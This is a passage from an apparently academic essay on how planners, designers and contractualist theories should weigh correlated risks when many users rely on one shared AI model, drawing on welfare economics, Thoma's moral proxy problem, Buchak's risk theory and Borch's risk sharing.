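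*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) makes the most developed case for the shared fate. It uses the equally distributed equivalent, the level of utility that would be just as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it. Suppose a coin toss gives either Ann or Bob 4 units of utility and leaves the other with 0. One inequality-averse way to find the equivalent is to average the square roots of the two utilities and square the result, which gives 1, well below the plain average of 2. The planner then takes the expected value of the equivalent across the possible outcomes. If opposite sides of the coin favour Ann and Bob, the equivalent is 1 however it lands. If one side gives both of them 4 and the other gives both 0, the equivalent is 4 or 0, with an expected value of 2, so the planner prefers this correlated gamble. Applied to a large population, the same calculation gives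 0.50 for policy A and 0.25 for policy B.

Fleurbaey derives this form of criterion from modest assumptions. Under dominance, the planner should prefer one prospect to another if it turns out better whatever happens. The planner should also follow a unanimous preference when there is no risk, or when everyone is certain to end up equal. Fleurbaey then replaces each possible outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, which dominance gives the planner no reason to object to. Everyone is now equally well off in every outcome, so they all face the same gamble, and the planner should judge it by the expected utility of any one of them.

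Fleurbaey therefore respects unanimity in the opposite cases from Al-Najjar and Pomatto. Restricted Pareto requires the planner to follow everyone's wishes about independent risks, but not about correlated ones. Fleurbaey's principle requires it when people will win or lose together, but not when some will win and others lose. His reason concerns what people would want if they knew more. When the coin must favour either Ann or Bob, the planner already knows that one will win and the other will lose. Their agreement depends on not knowing who will lose, and the loser would withdraw it on finding out. When both will win or both will lose, no such conflict will arise, so their agreement carries more weight. This is a good argument against letting unanimity settle the case for policy B, but it doesn't show that B is worse, since B's predictable total is still an advantage.

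By this criterion, if a hazard threatens two people and has one expected death if it strikes, preventing it is most urgent when it would certainly kill exactly one of them, less urgent when their risks are independent, and least urgent when it would kill both or neither. Fleurbaey accepts this uncomfortable ranking, conceding that putting the last case lowest is less intuitive, but attributes the contrary intuition to a worry that a catastrophe in one generation endangers the next. If the planner has counted everyone affected, including future people, the calculation already includes that danger.

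Al-Najjar and Pomatto point out that under Fleurbaey's criterion, a planner can dislike correlated risk only by favouring inequality between people. They suggest a more general formula, which applies a concave function to the equally distributed equivalent and would let a planner dislike both correlated risk and inequality, but they don't know what axioms would justify it. With the equivalent used for Ann and Bob, taking the square root gives 0.50 for both policies A and B. The two aversions cancel, so the planner is indifferent to correlation, like Harsanyi's. Taking the fourth root instead gives 0.50 for A and 0.71 for B, so the planner prefers B. Whether the planner objects to a shared model therefore depends on how strongly they dislike correlated risk and inequality.

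Both approaches have trouble with people whom a decision doesn't affect. Suppose Bob has a certain utility of 2 and Ann may swap her own certain 2 for an even chance of 4 or 0. Ann is indifferent and Bob is unaffected, but a planner using Fleurbaey's criterion with square roots values the swap at 1.71 instead of 2, because it would leave the two unequal. Fleurbaey notes that the dead are the clearest case of an unaffected group, and that it seems odd for their past welfare to influence decisions about future risks. One could require the planner to follow the wishes of any group that shares a risk while everyone else faces none. Fleurbaey proves that this requirement, combined with dominance, leads back to a weighted sum of utilities, which doesn't depend on how people's risks are correlated.

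Aggregate risk aversion has the same problem. Suppose half the population shares one coin toss between utilities of 1 and 0, and ϕ is the square root. If the other half has a utility of 0, the planner would accept a certain utility of 0.25 for each person in the first half in place of the toss. If the other half has a utility of 1, the planner would want at least 0.46. A defender could answer that the ruin of one group is less dangerous to a prosperous society. That answer is more persuasive if the prosperous half can help the first half, but then the first half's outcomes no longer depend only on the coin toss.

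### Equal risks and large accidents

Equality can also mean equal exposure to risk beforehand, and this too can conflict with avoiding disasters. Ralph Keeney showed this in 1980 for risks of death that are independent between people. In a simple case, one of two people is certain to die and the other is certain to live. A policy that gives each an independent 50% chance of dying is more equal, and the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both die. In general, when risks are independent, shifting risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one always spreads out the distribution of the number of deaths, as long as it doesn't reverse which of them is more exposed.

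Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend this to risks that are correlated. They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if both have the same mean but anyone with a concave utility for the number of deaths would prefer the other. For two people with fixed individual risks, the distribution becomes more catastrophic exactly when their correlation rises. If the individual risks also change, with the expected number of deaths unchanged, what matters is whether the chance of both dying goes up. That chance is

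*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In their example, two people have independent risks of one half and one quarter, so both die with probability one eighth. A policy then equalises the risks at three eighths each. If the risks stay independent, the chance of both dying rises to about 14%, as Keeney's result implies. If the policy also lowers the correlation to about −0.07, the chance is again one eighth. At a correlation of −0.6 the chance is zero, so the policy has made the risks more equal and the distribution less catastrophic. At a correlation of 1, the chance is three eighths. A policy can therefore avoid Keeney's conflict, but only if it lowers the correlation enough.

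With more than two people, the result still holds if the policy leaves the links among everyone else's risks unchanged. Correlations between pairs are not enough to establish that it holds. Bernard and colleagues construct a case in which three people's risks are pairwise uncorrelated before and after a transfer of risk. The transfer raises the variance of the number of deaths but lowers the chance that all three die from one eighth to zero.

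They give an example very close to a shared AI model. A better navigation system for cars reduces the differences between good and bad drivers, which makes their accident risks more equal, but a software bug might make the system fail in every car on the same day. Moving people from advisers of varying quality to one AI model would likewise make their risks more equal and their failures correlated. In a large group, the correlation affects the variance of the number of failures far more than the equalising does. If half of 10,000 people have no risk of failure and the other half have an independent 2% risk, the variance is 98. Giving everyone an independent 1% risk raises it to 99. Adding a correlation of 0.05 between each pair of people raises it to about 49,600.

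### Fair chances and attitudes to risk

Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 on grounds of fairness. If only Ann or Bob can have a prize, a utilitarian is indifferent between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it, because the total utility is the same either way. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. His objection is to the assumption that the planner maximises expected utility, not to the Pareto principle. It gives no reason to choose between policies A and B, which both offer everyone the same chance. It would count against a model whose known faults always fall on the same people, such as the speakers of one language.

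A planner who follows Diamond judges a policy by how equal people's expected utilities are. In Fleurbaey's example, a change in the climate will either help the high latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse, and the resulting distribution of well-being will be much worse in either case. If nobody's expected utility falls, the planner must call the change harmless while knowing that the result will be bad. Fleurbaey follows John Broome in suggesting another way to respect Diamond's intuition. If having had a fair chance is good for a person, it belongs in that person's utility, and the coin toss then ranks higher without any change to the theory.

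A more recent difficulty affects even the case where everyone shares a fate. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, start with the well-being of individuals and prove that three plausible principles can't all be true:

- If one person's situation is at least as good as another's however events turn out, it is at least as good beforehand.
- A given person's prospects rank in the order of that person's own expected utility.
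- When there is no risk, attitudes to risk are irrelevant to how well off someone is. Two people who both prefer more money and have the same income are equally well off, even if one of them is more cautious.

In the proof, a cautious person is indifferent between two gambles, but a bold person prefers one of them. If both people hold the same gamble, they have the same income whatever the outcome, so by the third principle they end up equally well off. Then, by the first principle, they are also equally well off beforehand. This is true of each gamble. Since the cautious person is equally well off with either gamble, the bold person must be too, which contradicts the bold person's preference.

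Fleurbaey and Zuber show a consequence of giving up the first principle and judging each person by the certain income they would accept in place of their gamble. A cautious person faces an even chance of 10,000 or 40,000, and a bold person faces an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000. The cautious person has a square-root utility function, so their gamble is worth a certain 22,500 to them. The bold person cares only about the average, so theirs is worth 23,000. The bold person therefore counts as better off, even though they will have less money than the cautious person whichever outcome occurs.

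The same contradiction arises for whole societies, even if the planner follows unanimous wishes only when everyone is sure to end up equal. This restricted rule is Fleurbaey's principle for shared fates, so the contradiction applies directly to policy A. Fleurbaey and Zuber see two reasonable ways to avoid it. The planner can treat risk aversion as a burden that makes people worse off even when they face no risk, or can judge everyone's risks by a common utility function that may not match their own attitudes. Fleurbaey and Zuber know of no theory for choosing a reasonable common function. Even a planner who wants to honour people's acceptance of a shared risk must therefore decide how much their attitudes to risk should count.

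### Overriding a unanimous preference

Utilitarians object that aggregate risk aversion can override what every affected person prefers. So far policies A and B have offered each person the same odds, so choosing B went against nobody's wishes. But a planner who strictly prefers B will still prefer it if its odds get slightly worse. With the square root as ϕ, the planner would choose B even if it gave each person only a 30% chance of the good outcome, compared with 50% under A. Everyone would prefer A, and in a population of a thousand the expected number who do well would fall from 500 to 300. In the shared-fault example, the same planner would reject a model with a 1% failure rate in favour of separate advisers who fail 1.4% of the time. All 10,000 users would have voted against that decision, and on average 40 more of them would suffer a failure each year.

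A less concave ϕ leads to smaller sacrifices. If ϕ raises average utility to the power 0.9, the planner accepts B only if it offers each person at least about a 46% chance. But the planner then has only a weak concern about correlation, valuing A at 0.50 and B at 0.54. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves more generally that if a planner violates the Pareto principle only slightly, the planner's utility must be close to a weighted sum, so no planner can be strongly averse to aggregate risk and still respect unanimous preferences nearly always.

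Utilitarians can add that people's utilities already include, or should include, much of what makes a mass failure frightening. For example, an overloaded support team makes each user's prospects worse under the shared model, so a utilitarian will oppose that model without needing ϕ. Applying a concave ϕ as well would count the same harm twice. In practice, planners often can't estimate these knock-on effects, and a concave ϕ might serve as a rough allowance for them. Its shape should then come from evidence about how damage grows with the number of failures. Sharing losses may also make independent risks better for each individual, which is another reason for B that a utilitarian can accept.

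Suppose the planner has counted every such effect and the individuals' prospects are still the same or better under A. The utilitarian reply is then hard to answer on the individuals' behalf, because by their own judgment the planner's caution makes them worse off. A defender of aggregate risk aversion can still question what the individuals have agreed to. Al-Najjar and Pomatto assume, as most economists do, that each person's utility depends only on what happens to that person. Unanimity in their model therefore means that each user has accepted a 1% risk to themselves, not that anyone has considered a 0.5% chance that all 10,000 fail together. Gajdos and colleagues argue that people do care how many others share their fate, and that few would choose to die alone. If users have preferences about the whole distribution of harm, the planner can act on them without violating the Pareto principle,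 but those preferences could favour either policy.

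## What individual consent covers when one designer chooses for many

A user who accepts a 1% risk of failure before anyone knows the outcome gives ex-ante consent. The model's designer makes a choice that no user faces, because one setting governs every copy. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether an AI system should handle risk as its user would or as someone in control of all the systems would. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem, because the system acts as a proxy for a human and it is often unclear which one.

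### A proxy for the user or for the designer

In Thoma's first case, a rescue centre run by an artificial agent can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is sure to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number saved is higher at the second accident (1.5), so a system that is risk neutral about lives will send the team there. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first accident and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. A risk-neutral system would still choose the second accident if the chance of saving three people were only 34%, because the expected number saved would be 1.02.

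Engineers usually build in risk neutrality without debating it, by designing the system to maximise the expected value of a function that scores outcomes. Developers can also end up with a model whose risk attitude nobody chose. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave models partial information in navigation, emergency medicine and investment tasks, and asked them to rate the danger before choosing what to do. This separates a model's assessment of the danger from how cautiously it acts. Some of the models had stable risk attitudes. Everyone who relies on such a model would have its risk attitude applied to their decisions, even if their own is different.

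Insisting on the safe option looks far too cautious once a designer settles 100 rescue choices together. Always choosing the first accident, the safe option, saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is about 0.04% (Thoma puts it at under 0.5%).

In the second case, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths, although the expected number of deaths is lower if they move. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance of more than 250 deaths is about 0.7% if the cars change lanes and over 99% if they don't. Thoma concludes that a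 system acting for the designer should be risk neutral in each choice, because the total result is almost certainly better.

The argument comes from a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1963. A colleague refused a single coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, but would accept 100 of them. Samuelson proved that expected utility theory rules out this pair of choices if the colleague would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses the colleague would refuse the last one, and so must prefer 99 tosses to 100. The same reasoning applies to the 99th toss, and so on back to the first.

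Thoma's rescue case is Samuelson's bet with lives in place of money. Compared with the sure rescue, going to the second accident gains two lives or loses one. Over 100 attempts, either bet comes out behind only if 33 or fewer succeed. Thoma avoids Samuelson's charge of inconsistency because the cautious choice belongs to a user who faces only one rescue, and the bold choice belongs to a designer who faces only the whole series.

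### The same choices with a shared fault

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents. Someone who would refuse one coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 may well accept 100 of them, so caution makes less sense if automation lets people make important choices many more times. They then warn that automated systems are often correlated with one another, but don't say how that affects the argument about repetition.

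Thoma states that the repeated choices are independent, and the figures change a great deal without that assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared fault gives all 100 rescues the same outcome, with success and failure equally likely, and that otherwise the rescues are independent. Each rescue still has a 50% chance of success, and the expected number saved is still 150. But the chance of saving fewer than 100 people rises to about 5%, and in nearly all of those cases the teams save nobody. Adding more rescues doesn't reduce this risk, which would still be 5% with a million.

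If all 100,000 lane changes share one outcome, the designer must choose between a 0.1% chance of 200,000 deaths if the cars change lanes and a 0.3% chance of 100,000 deaths if they don't. Changing lanes still has fewer expected deaths, 200 compared with 300. But more than 99% of the time nobody dies under either setting, so changing lanes is no longer "almost certainly better". The designer faces the driver's original choice with every death multiplied by 100,000. Anyone who thought the driver was entitled to be cautious has no obvious reason to think the designer isn't.

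Complete sharing is unrealistic here because whether a pedestrian trips has nothing to do with the software, but the cars do share a way of estimating danger. Suppose the 0.1% figure averages two possibilities: an 80% chance that the software judges the speed of approaching cars well and the true risk of a crash is 0.05%, and a 20% chance that it underestimates their speed and the true risk is 0.3%. Changing lanes then kills about 100 people in the first case and about 600 in the second, compared with about 300 for staying in lane. The expected number is still 200, but there is a one in five chance that changing lanes doubles the deaths compared with staying in lane. If the designer could revise the setting after the first 10,000 cases, they would see about 60 deaths in the second case, instead of the 10 expected in the first, and could stop the cars from changing lanes. In Thoma's example,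 however, the designer must settle every choice in advance.

When the risky option is only slightly better on average, it takes far more rescues than Thoma's figures suggest before it is unlikely to do worse than the safe option, even without a shared fault. If the chance of saving three people is 34%, a designer who always chooses the second accident has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the safe option would save in 100 independent rescues. It would take about 33,000 independent rescues to bring the chance of doing worse below 0.5%. If there were a 10% chance that all the rescues shared one outcome, the chance of doing worse would never fall below 6.6%.

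Thoma doesn't settle whose proxy an artificial agent should be. Reasonable people disagree about risk, which supports letting users choose their own settings, and holding users responsible for decisions they would never have made seems unfair. But designers decide many cases at once, and whether a particular car ever meets a stumbling pedestrian is partly luck, so blaming its owner also seems unfair. Personal settings would do little about a shared fault, however, because cautious and bold drivers would get cars that act differently on the same estimate, and all the cars would share any error in it.

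### Complaints considered one person at a time

Individual consent fits most naturally within contractualism, the moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed. The theory holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time and don't add up small complaints to outweigh a large one.

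Contractualists have to decide what counts as a complaint under risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex-ante answer, as Aaron James did in 2012. On this view, a person's complaint against a policy depends on the expected value the policy gives them in advance. This explains why a vaccination programme can be acceptable even though some child will almost certainly react badly to the vaccine, because every child's prospects are better with the programme than without it.

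Ex-ante contractualists have no reason to prefer policy B, with its separate coin tosses, to policy A, with its single toss, because both offer each person the same prospects. Their method also gives little weight to macro risk. If a fault strikes 10,000 people, each victim's complaint has the same strength as if the fault had struck that person alone.

Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that ex-ante contractualism has consequences few contractualists could accept, and that they should judge complaints ex post. But almost any large activity eventually harms someone badly. If an aeroplane crashes into a house, the person killed has a stronger complaint than any traveller would have had about taking the train instead, so the ex-post view may forbid flying. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, argues that the ex-ante view gives moral weight to irrelevant information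 about who will be harmed, while the ex-post view gives the wrong answer about many ordinary social risks. Suikkanen's compromise counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they had to live under.

Ex-post contractualists may even favour correlation. If 10,000 users consult separate advisers who each fail 1% of the time, somebody will almost certainly suffer a failure. If the users all share one outcome with the same 1% failure rate, there is a 99% chance that nobody will. Someone who discounts a victim's complaint by the chance that there will be any victim should therefore prefer the shared model. A contractualist who fears mass failure has to show that it makes things worse for each victim, for instance because help is harder to get.

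In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer offers a third view, which discounts complaints by objective risk instead of perceived risk. The difference could matter a good deal for AI models. Suppose a flaw is already in the weights, and a particular user is bound to ask the question that triggers it. Even if everybody put that user's risk at 1%, the harm was objectively close to certain, so Steuwer's view would barely discount the complaint. The same is true of a human adviser with a fixed misconception.

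### What people would say if they knew more

Fleurbaey objects to relying on unanimity that depends on not knowing who will lose, and his objection rests on a more general principle. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) describes two children, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can choose one of two medicines to give them both. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired sight, which has a utility of 0.8. The second leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with severely impaired sight (0.65), and each child has an even chance of either outcome. The second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so a guardian acting for either of them would choose it.

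Teresa cares about equality and gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. She would choose the first medicine if she knew Adam would be the lucky one, and also if she knew Bill would be. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if she can already tell what she would choose with full information, she should choose it now.

As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out, this argument fails when everyone shares one fate. If the second medicine gave either both children perfect sight or both severely impaired sight, Teresa would want it in the first case but not in the second, so she couldn't tell what she would choose with full information. The argument doesn't rank policies A and B either, because everyone does at least as well under A as under B if A's coin lands well, and at least as well under B as under A if it lands badly.

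Strictly, the argument doesn't apply to independent risks. If each child had a separate coin toss, both would be lucky one time in four, and Teresa would prefer the second medicine when they were. In a large population the chance that everyone is lucky is negligible, so the argument is almost as strong as in the original case. Consent to a fully shared risk carries more weight only by comparison, because the argument gives no positive reason to follow that consent.

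Mahtani shows in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that whether everyone prefers a policy can depend on how one describes the people. A doctor has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose is worth 4, and none is worth 0. The doctor knows that a Ms Smith has arrived first and that a Ms Jones is on her way, but not which of them is Alice. If the first to arrive gets the full dose, Alice and Belinda each have an expected value of 5, more than the 4 they would each get from splitting it. But the same two women, described as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, have expected values of 10 and 0. Giving the full dose to the first to arrive is therefore better than splitting it for both women under one pair of names, but worse for one of them under the other.

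Mahtani's preferred solution is to count a policy as better for everyone only if it is better for each person under every set of descriptions that the decision-maker knows to cover each person exactly once. This test is easy to pass when a fault would strike all users or none, because "the unluckiest user" has the same outcome as everybody else, but it may not be when a fault would affect only some users. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 users take a certain pair of drugs, and there is a 50% chance that the model gives dangerous advice about the combination. A user picked by account number has a 1% risk, but one picked by prescription has a risk of either 50% or zero. Even if all 10,000 accept a 1% risk, a developer who knows about the drugs can't treat this as agreement to the 50% risk that 200 of them face.

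People may also agree on a choice while disagreeing about the facts, which Mongin (2016) called spurious unanimity in a paper written in 1997. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. An update to an AI model could produce the same pattern. Suppose it will either improve the model's medical answers and worsen its legal ones, or do the reverse, with gains and losses of equal size. Patients think the first is more likely and people with lawsuits think the second is, so both groups welcome the update, even though no single probability would make it a good bet for both.

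This particular problem can't arise if the same event is good for everyone. Suppose all users gain if a model is sound and lose if it is flawed, and each accepts the model if they think the probability that it is sound is above some personal threshold. If they all accept it, the probability assigned by the user with the highest threshold is above everyone else's threshold too, so that user's belief would support everyone's choice. The model may still be flawed, in which case they all lose.

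Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, distinguish uncertainty where people agree on the probabilities from uncertainty where they disagree. Under one of their two proposals, society follows unanimous preferences about the first kind only and forms its own probabilities about the second. This fits the mixture model of failures quite well. Users might agree about their individual risk from a model in a known condition, because testers can measure error rates, but disagree about whether the model has a hidden flaw. A planner who adopted the proposal would defer to users about idiosyncratic risk and judge the shared flaw independently.

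Mongin and Pivato also object to averaging people's probabilities, because people may have what they call complementary ignorance. For example, a pharmacist might know that any recent change to a model's drug data would have introduced an error, and an engineer might know that there was a recent change. Each thinks an error is unlikely, so the average of their estimates is also low, but together they have enough information to conclude that the error exists.

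### Whose caution should the model have?

Users who agree on the facts can still differ in how much risk they are willing to take. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows a rational person to give extra weight to bad outcomes. On this theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse one plus the possible gain multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the gain and *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance gets a weight of only a quarter, so the gamble in Thoma's rescue case is worth 0.75 lives, less than the one life that the team could save for certain.

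Under Buchak's Risk Principle, anyone who decides for another person should use that person's own attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice is never very good or very bad. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or we know that the person would take the gamble. As a rough limit on reasonable caution, she suggests treating an even chance of the better outcome as if it were about one in six.

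A developer who knows little about its users would therefore build a very cautious model. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution also does harm. A financial adviser who avoids risks that a client wanted to take denies the client a chance at higher returns, and the client can reasonably complain. They argue that treating losses as more serious than missed gains is already risk averse, so it can't serve as a neutral default.

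The Risk Principle covers decisions for one person. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) describes two ways to choose for a group. One can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply the risk function to the totals, or apply the risk function to each person's prospects and then add up the results. Mogensen (2022), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the difference with a choice between giving two people 5 units of welfare each and tossing a coin to give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both people have the risk function *p*². Adding across people first favors the coin toss, because the total is certain to be 11 instead of 10. Applying the risk function to each person first favors the equal split, because the toss is worth only 2.75 to each person instead of 5.

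The order also determines whether correlation matters. Suppose policies A and B have the same risk function, and a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the planner adds across people first, policy A gives an even chance of an average of 1 or 0, so its value is 0.25. Policy B has a value of about 0.5 in a large population, because the average is almost certain to be close to 0.5. If the planner starts with each person's prospects, both policies have a value of 0.25 per person, so a planner who is highly averse to risk on every user's behalf can still be indifferent to whether they all fail together.

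Mogensen argues that respect for people's risk attitudes supports starting with each person's prospects. In another of his examples, two people prefer one gamble to another, but the two gambles produce the same total welfare whichever ticket is drawn. A planner who adds first is indifferent between them and may pick the one that neither person wants. Richard Pettigrew, who favours adding first, replies that the planner has to justify only the choice of risk function to the people affected, not the final decision. Mogensen finds this unconvincing because the planner could give the same justification for either gamble. If Mogensen is right, respecting users' caution provides no reason to avoid correlated risk, and any such reason would have to be a concern about the overall result, of the kind the function ϕ expresses.

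A designer who does have that concern, and adds up lives first, can calculate how likely a shared outcome must be to reverse Thoma's advice. With the risk function *p*², 100 independent trips to the second accident are worth about 142 lives, compared with 100 for the safe option. If there is a 10% chance that all the rescues share one outcome, the trips are still worth about 129. The safe option becomes better only if that chance is above roughly 39%, or 25% for a designer close to Buchak's limit of reasonable caution. A modest chance of a shared fault therefore removes Thoma's near certainty without making the cautious setting the better choice.

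### What users would need to know

Consent to a risk means little if people don't know what they are accepting, and a failure rate leaves out things that affect the individual user. In the support-team example, a typical victim can expect to wait about half a day for help if failures are independent, but about 25 days if half of each user's risk comes from a shared fault. The chance of failure is 1% in both cases, so a user who knew only that number couldn't tell that the second model is much worse for them. They would also need to know how much of the risk they share with others and what help would be available after a mass failure.

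Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe users a duty of care. A developer is reckless if it knows about a risk and takes inadequate precautions, and negligent if it doesn't know but should have. They recommend extensive testing before release and publishing track records that ordinary users can understand. Customers choosing an AI travel agent, for instance, might see what share of flights its users missed and how long they spent in airports. They model this on the information that American retirement plans must give savers about their investments.

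Users could learn little about a rare shared fault from such track records. Another of their examples, a broker's table of investment portfolios, is closer to what users need. It lists each portfolio's average return and largest loss, which ranges from 14% for the conservative portfolio to 44.4% for the aggressive one. An equivalent for an AI model would be an estimate of how many users a single fault could affect and how long the developer would take to stop it. Developers might reasonably say they can't give a precise figure, but users would learn more from even a rough one than from an average.

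Clatterbuck and colleagues also suggest letting users choose from a menu of agents with different attitudes to risk. Users would then take on some responsibility for the level they select. The menu gives users control over how boldly an agent acts, but if every agent on it runs on the same model, choosing the most cautious one doesn't protect a user from a flaw in that model's weights.

A developer can also place responsibility on people who lack the information to exercise it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising it. Vasquez believed that an automatic braking system was working, but Uber had disabled it. The car gave no audible warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although the chair of the US safety board that investigated the crash also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety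 culture". Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a person's approval is real endorsement only if they have adequate information and time to consider what the system is doing. A user who clicks to accept an AI model's terms is usually in a weaker position than Vasquez was, because they have no training and can't see how the developer configured the system.

### People who never agreed

In Thoma's lane-changing case, the passenger of the self-driving car is safe whatever the car does. The people at risk are a pedestrian and two passengers in another car, none of whom chose the software. So even a setting that perfectly matched the passenger's attitude to risk would have the consent only of the passenger, not of the people it puts at risk. The accident victims in the rescue case didn't choose the rescue centre either.

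Clatterbuck and colleagues extend the developer's duties to everyone its agents affect, including people who receive an agent's emails and the millions who depend on an electricity grid that an agent controls. They also worry that if a few companies supply most agents, a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, but they have no comparable power over a developer. Adoption can also put pressure on people who stay out, and individual consent was not designed to handle that pressure.

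Some form of collective decision might take the place of unanimous consent. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules for deciding which options have society's consent when each person reports both how they rank the options and which ones they find acceptable. They give three grounds for excluding an option:

- Too few people find it acceptable.
- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
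- A clearly better option is available.

One voting rule protects minorities by letting a group block a share of the options in proportion to its size. Suppose there are ten plans for deploying a model, and a quarter of the population ranks the same two plans last and finds both unacceptable. That group can block both, even if everyone else is in favour. People who live near roads full of self-driving cars could use such a rule even if they have never bought such a car. Voters could also reject a plan because of its aggregate risk, even if their own risk is small. But the rule works only for people who are consulted, and it takes their rankings as given, even when these are based on mistaken beliefs about how likely a shared fault is.

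Contractualists who judge complaints in advance (ex ante) could answer that a risk to third parties is acceptable if those third parties can also expect to benefit overall, as pedestrians might if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. But the victims might then get no compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that in many cases ex-ante contractualists can't explain why victims of an acceptable risk should be compensated, because their theory has already taken the victims' complaints into account before anyone is hurt.

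## What sharing losses can and cannot do

Risk sharing is any arrangement that moves losses from those who suffer them to a wider group. Insurance is the most familiar kind, but families also share risk when they support a member who is out of work, as do states when they pay disaster relief out of taxes. If users share risk, it matters a good deal whether they suffer failures at the same time, because people who have just lost money have less to give. It makes no difference to an individual user if everyone bears their own loss.

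### Dividing a risk efficiently

Suppose Ann and Bob each have $4 and an even chance of losing $3, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their money. If only Ann loses, she has $1 and Bob has $4, so a little extra money is worth twice as much to her as to him. If only Bob loses, the reverse is true. Both therefore raise their expected utility by agreeing in advance that if only one of them loses, the other will pay them a small sum. Increasing the payment keeps helping both until it reaches $1.50, which leaves each with $2.50.

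Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied the same problem for insurance companies that trade risks with one another. A division of risk is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no change to it would benefit one member without hurting another. Borch proved that a division is efficient when there are fixed positive weights *k* such that

*k*₁*u*₁′(*y*₁) = *k*₂*u*₂′(*y*₂) = … = *k*ₙ*u*ₙ′(*y*ₙ)

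in every possible outcome. Here *y*ᵢ is what member *i* ends up with, and *u*ᵢ′ is that member's marginal utility, the value to them of a little extra money. If the ratio of Ann's marginal utility to Bob's were higher in one outcome than in another, Ann could take slightly more in the first and give up slightly more in the second, and both would gain. The weights reflect what each member brought to the group and how well they bargained.

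These equations, together with the requirement that the shares add up to the group's total wealth, determine each member's share. Each share therefore depends only on the total, not on who suffered the loss. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* calls this the mutuality principle and relates it to the economic effects of pandemics.

Sharing does not remove the risk in the group's total, and the same condition determines who bears it. *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* (Borch, 1985) defines risk tolerance as −*u*′/*u*″, which is large for someone whose marginal utility changes slowly as they gain or lose money. When the group's total falls by a dollar, each member bears a share proportional to their risk tolerance. If Ann's is $1,000 and Bob's is $3,000, Ann bears 25 cents and Bob 75 cents, and Ann compensates Bob with a payment agreed in advance. A member who is indifferent to risk has infinite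 tolerance and should bear all of the risk. The group's tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances, so a large group can reasonably accept a gamble that each member would refuse alone.

Few groups negotiate anything like this. According to Borch, in *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance*, the closest real example may be the mutual insurance clubs of shipowners, whose members divide losses in nearly fixed proportions. Ordinary trade may not produce an efficient division either. Borch's 1962 paper found that companies that take the price of risk as given generally don't reach one, so they have to negotiate. In the 1985 version, a competitive market does produce one, but only because Borch assumes that the market can price every possible portfolio.

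Borch also assumed that everybody agrees on the probabilities. Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates, groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the result, allows members to disagree. If Ann thinks a hidden flaw less likely than Bob does, both will expect to gain from a side bet in which Ann pays Bob if the flaw appears and Bob pays Ann if it doesn't. Their shares then depend on the flaw itself as well as on the total. Wilson linked the existence of syndicates whose members disagree to linear contracts, which give each member a fixed proportion of the total plus or minus a fixed sum. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected this. Linear contracts are enough for a syndicate to exist, but they are necessary only if the group must remain a syndicate whatever its members believe.

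### Why people who share losses care about correlation

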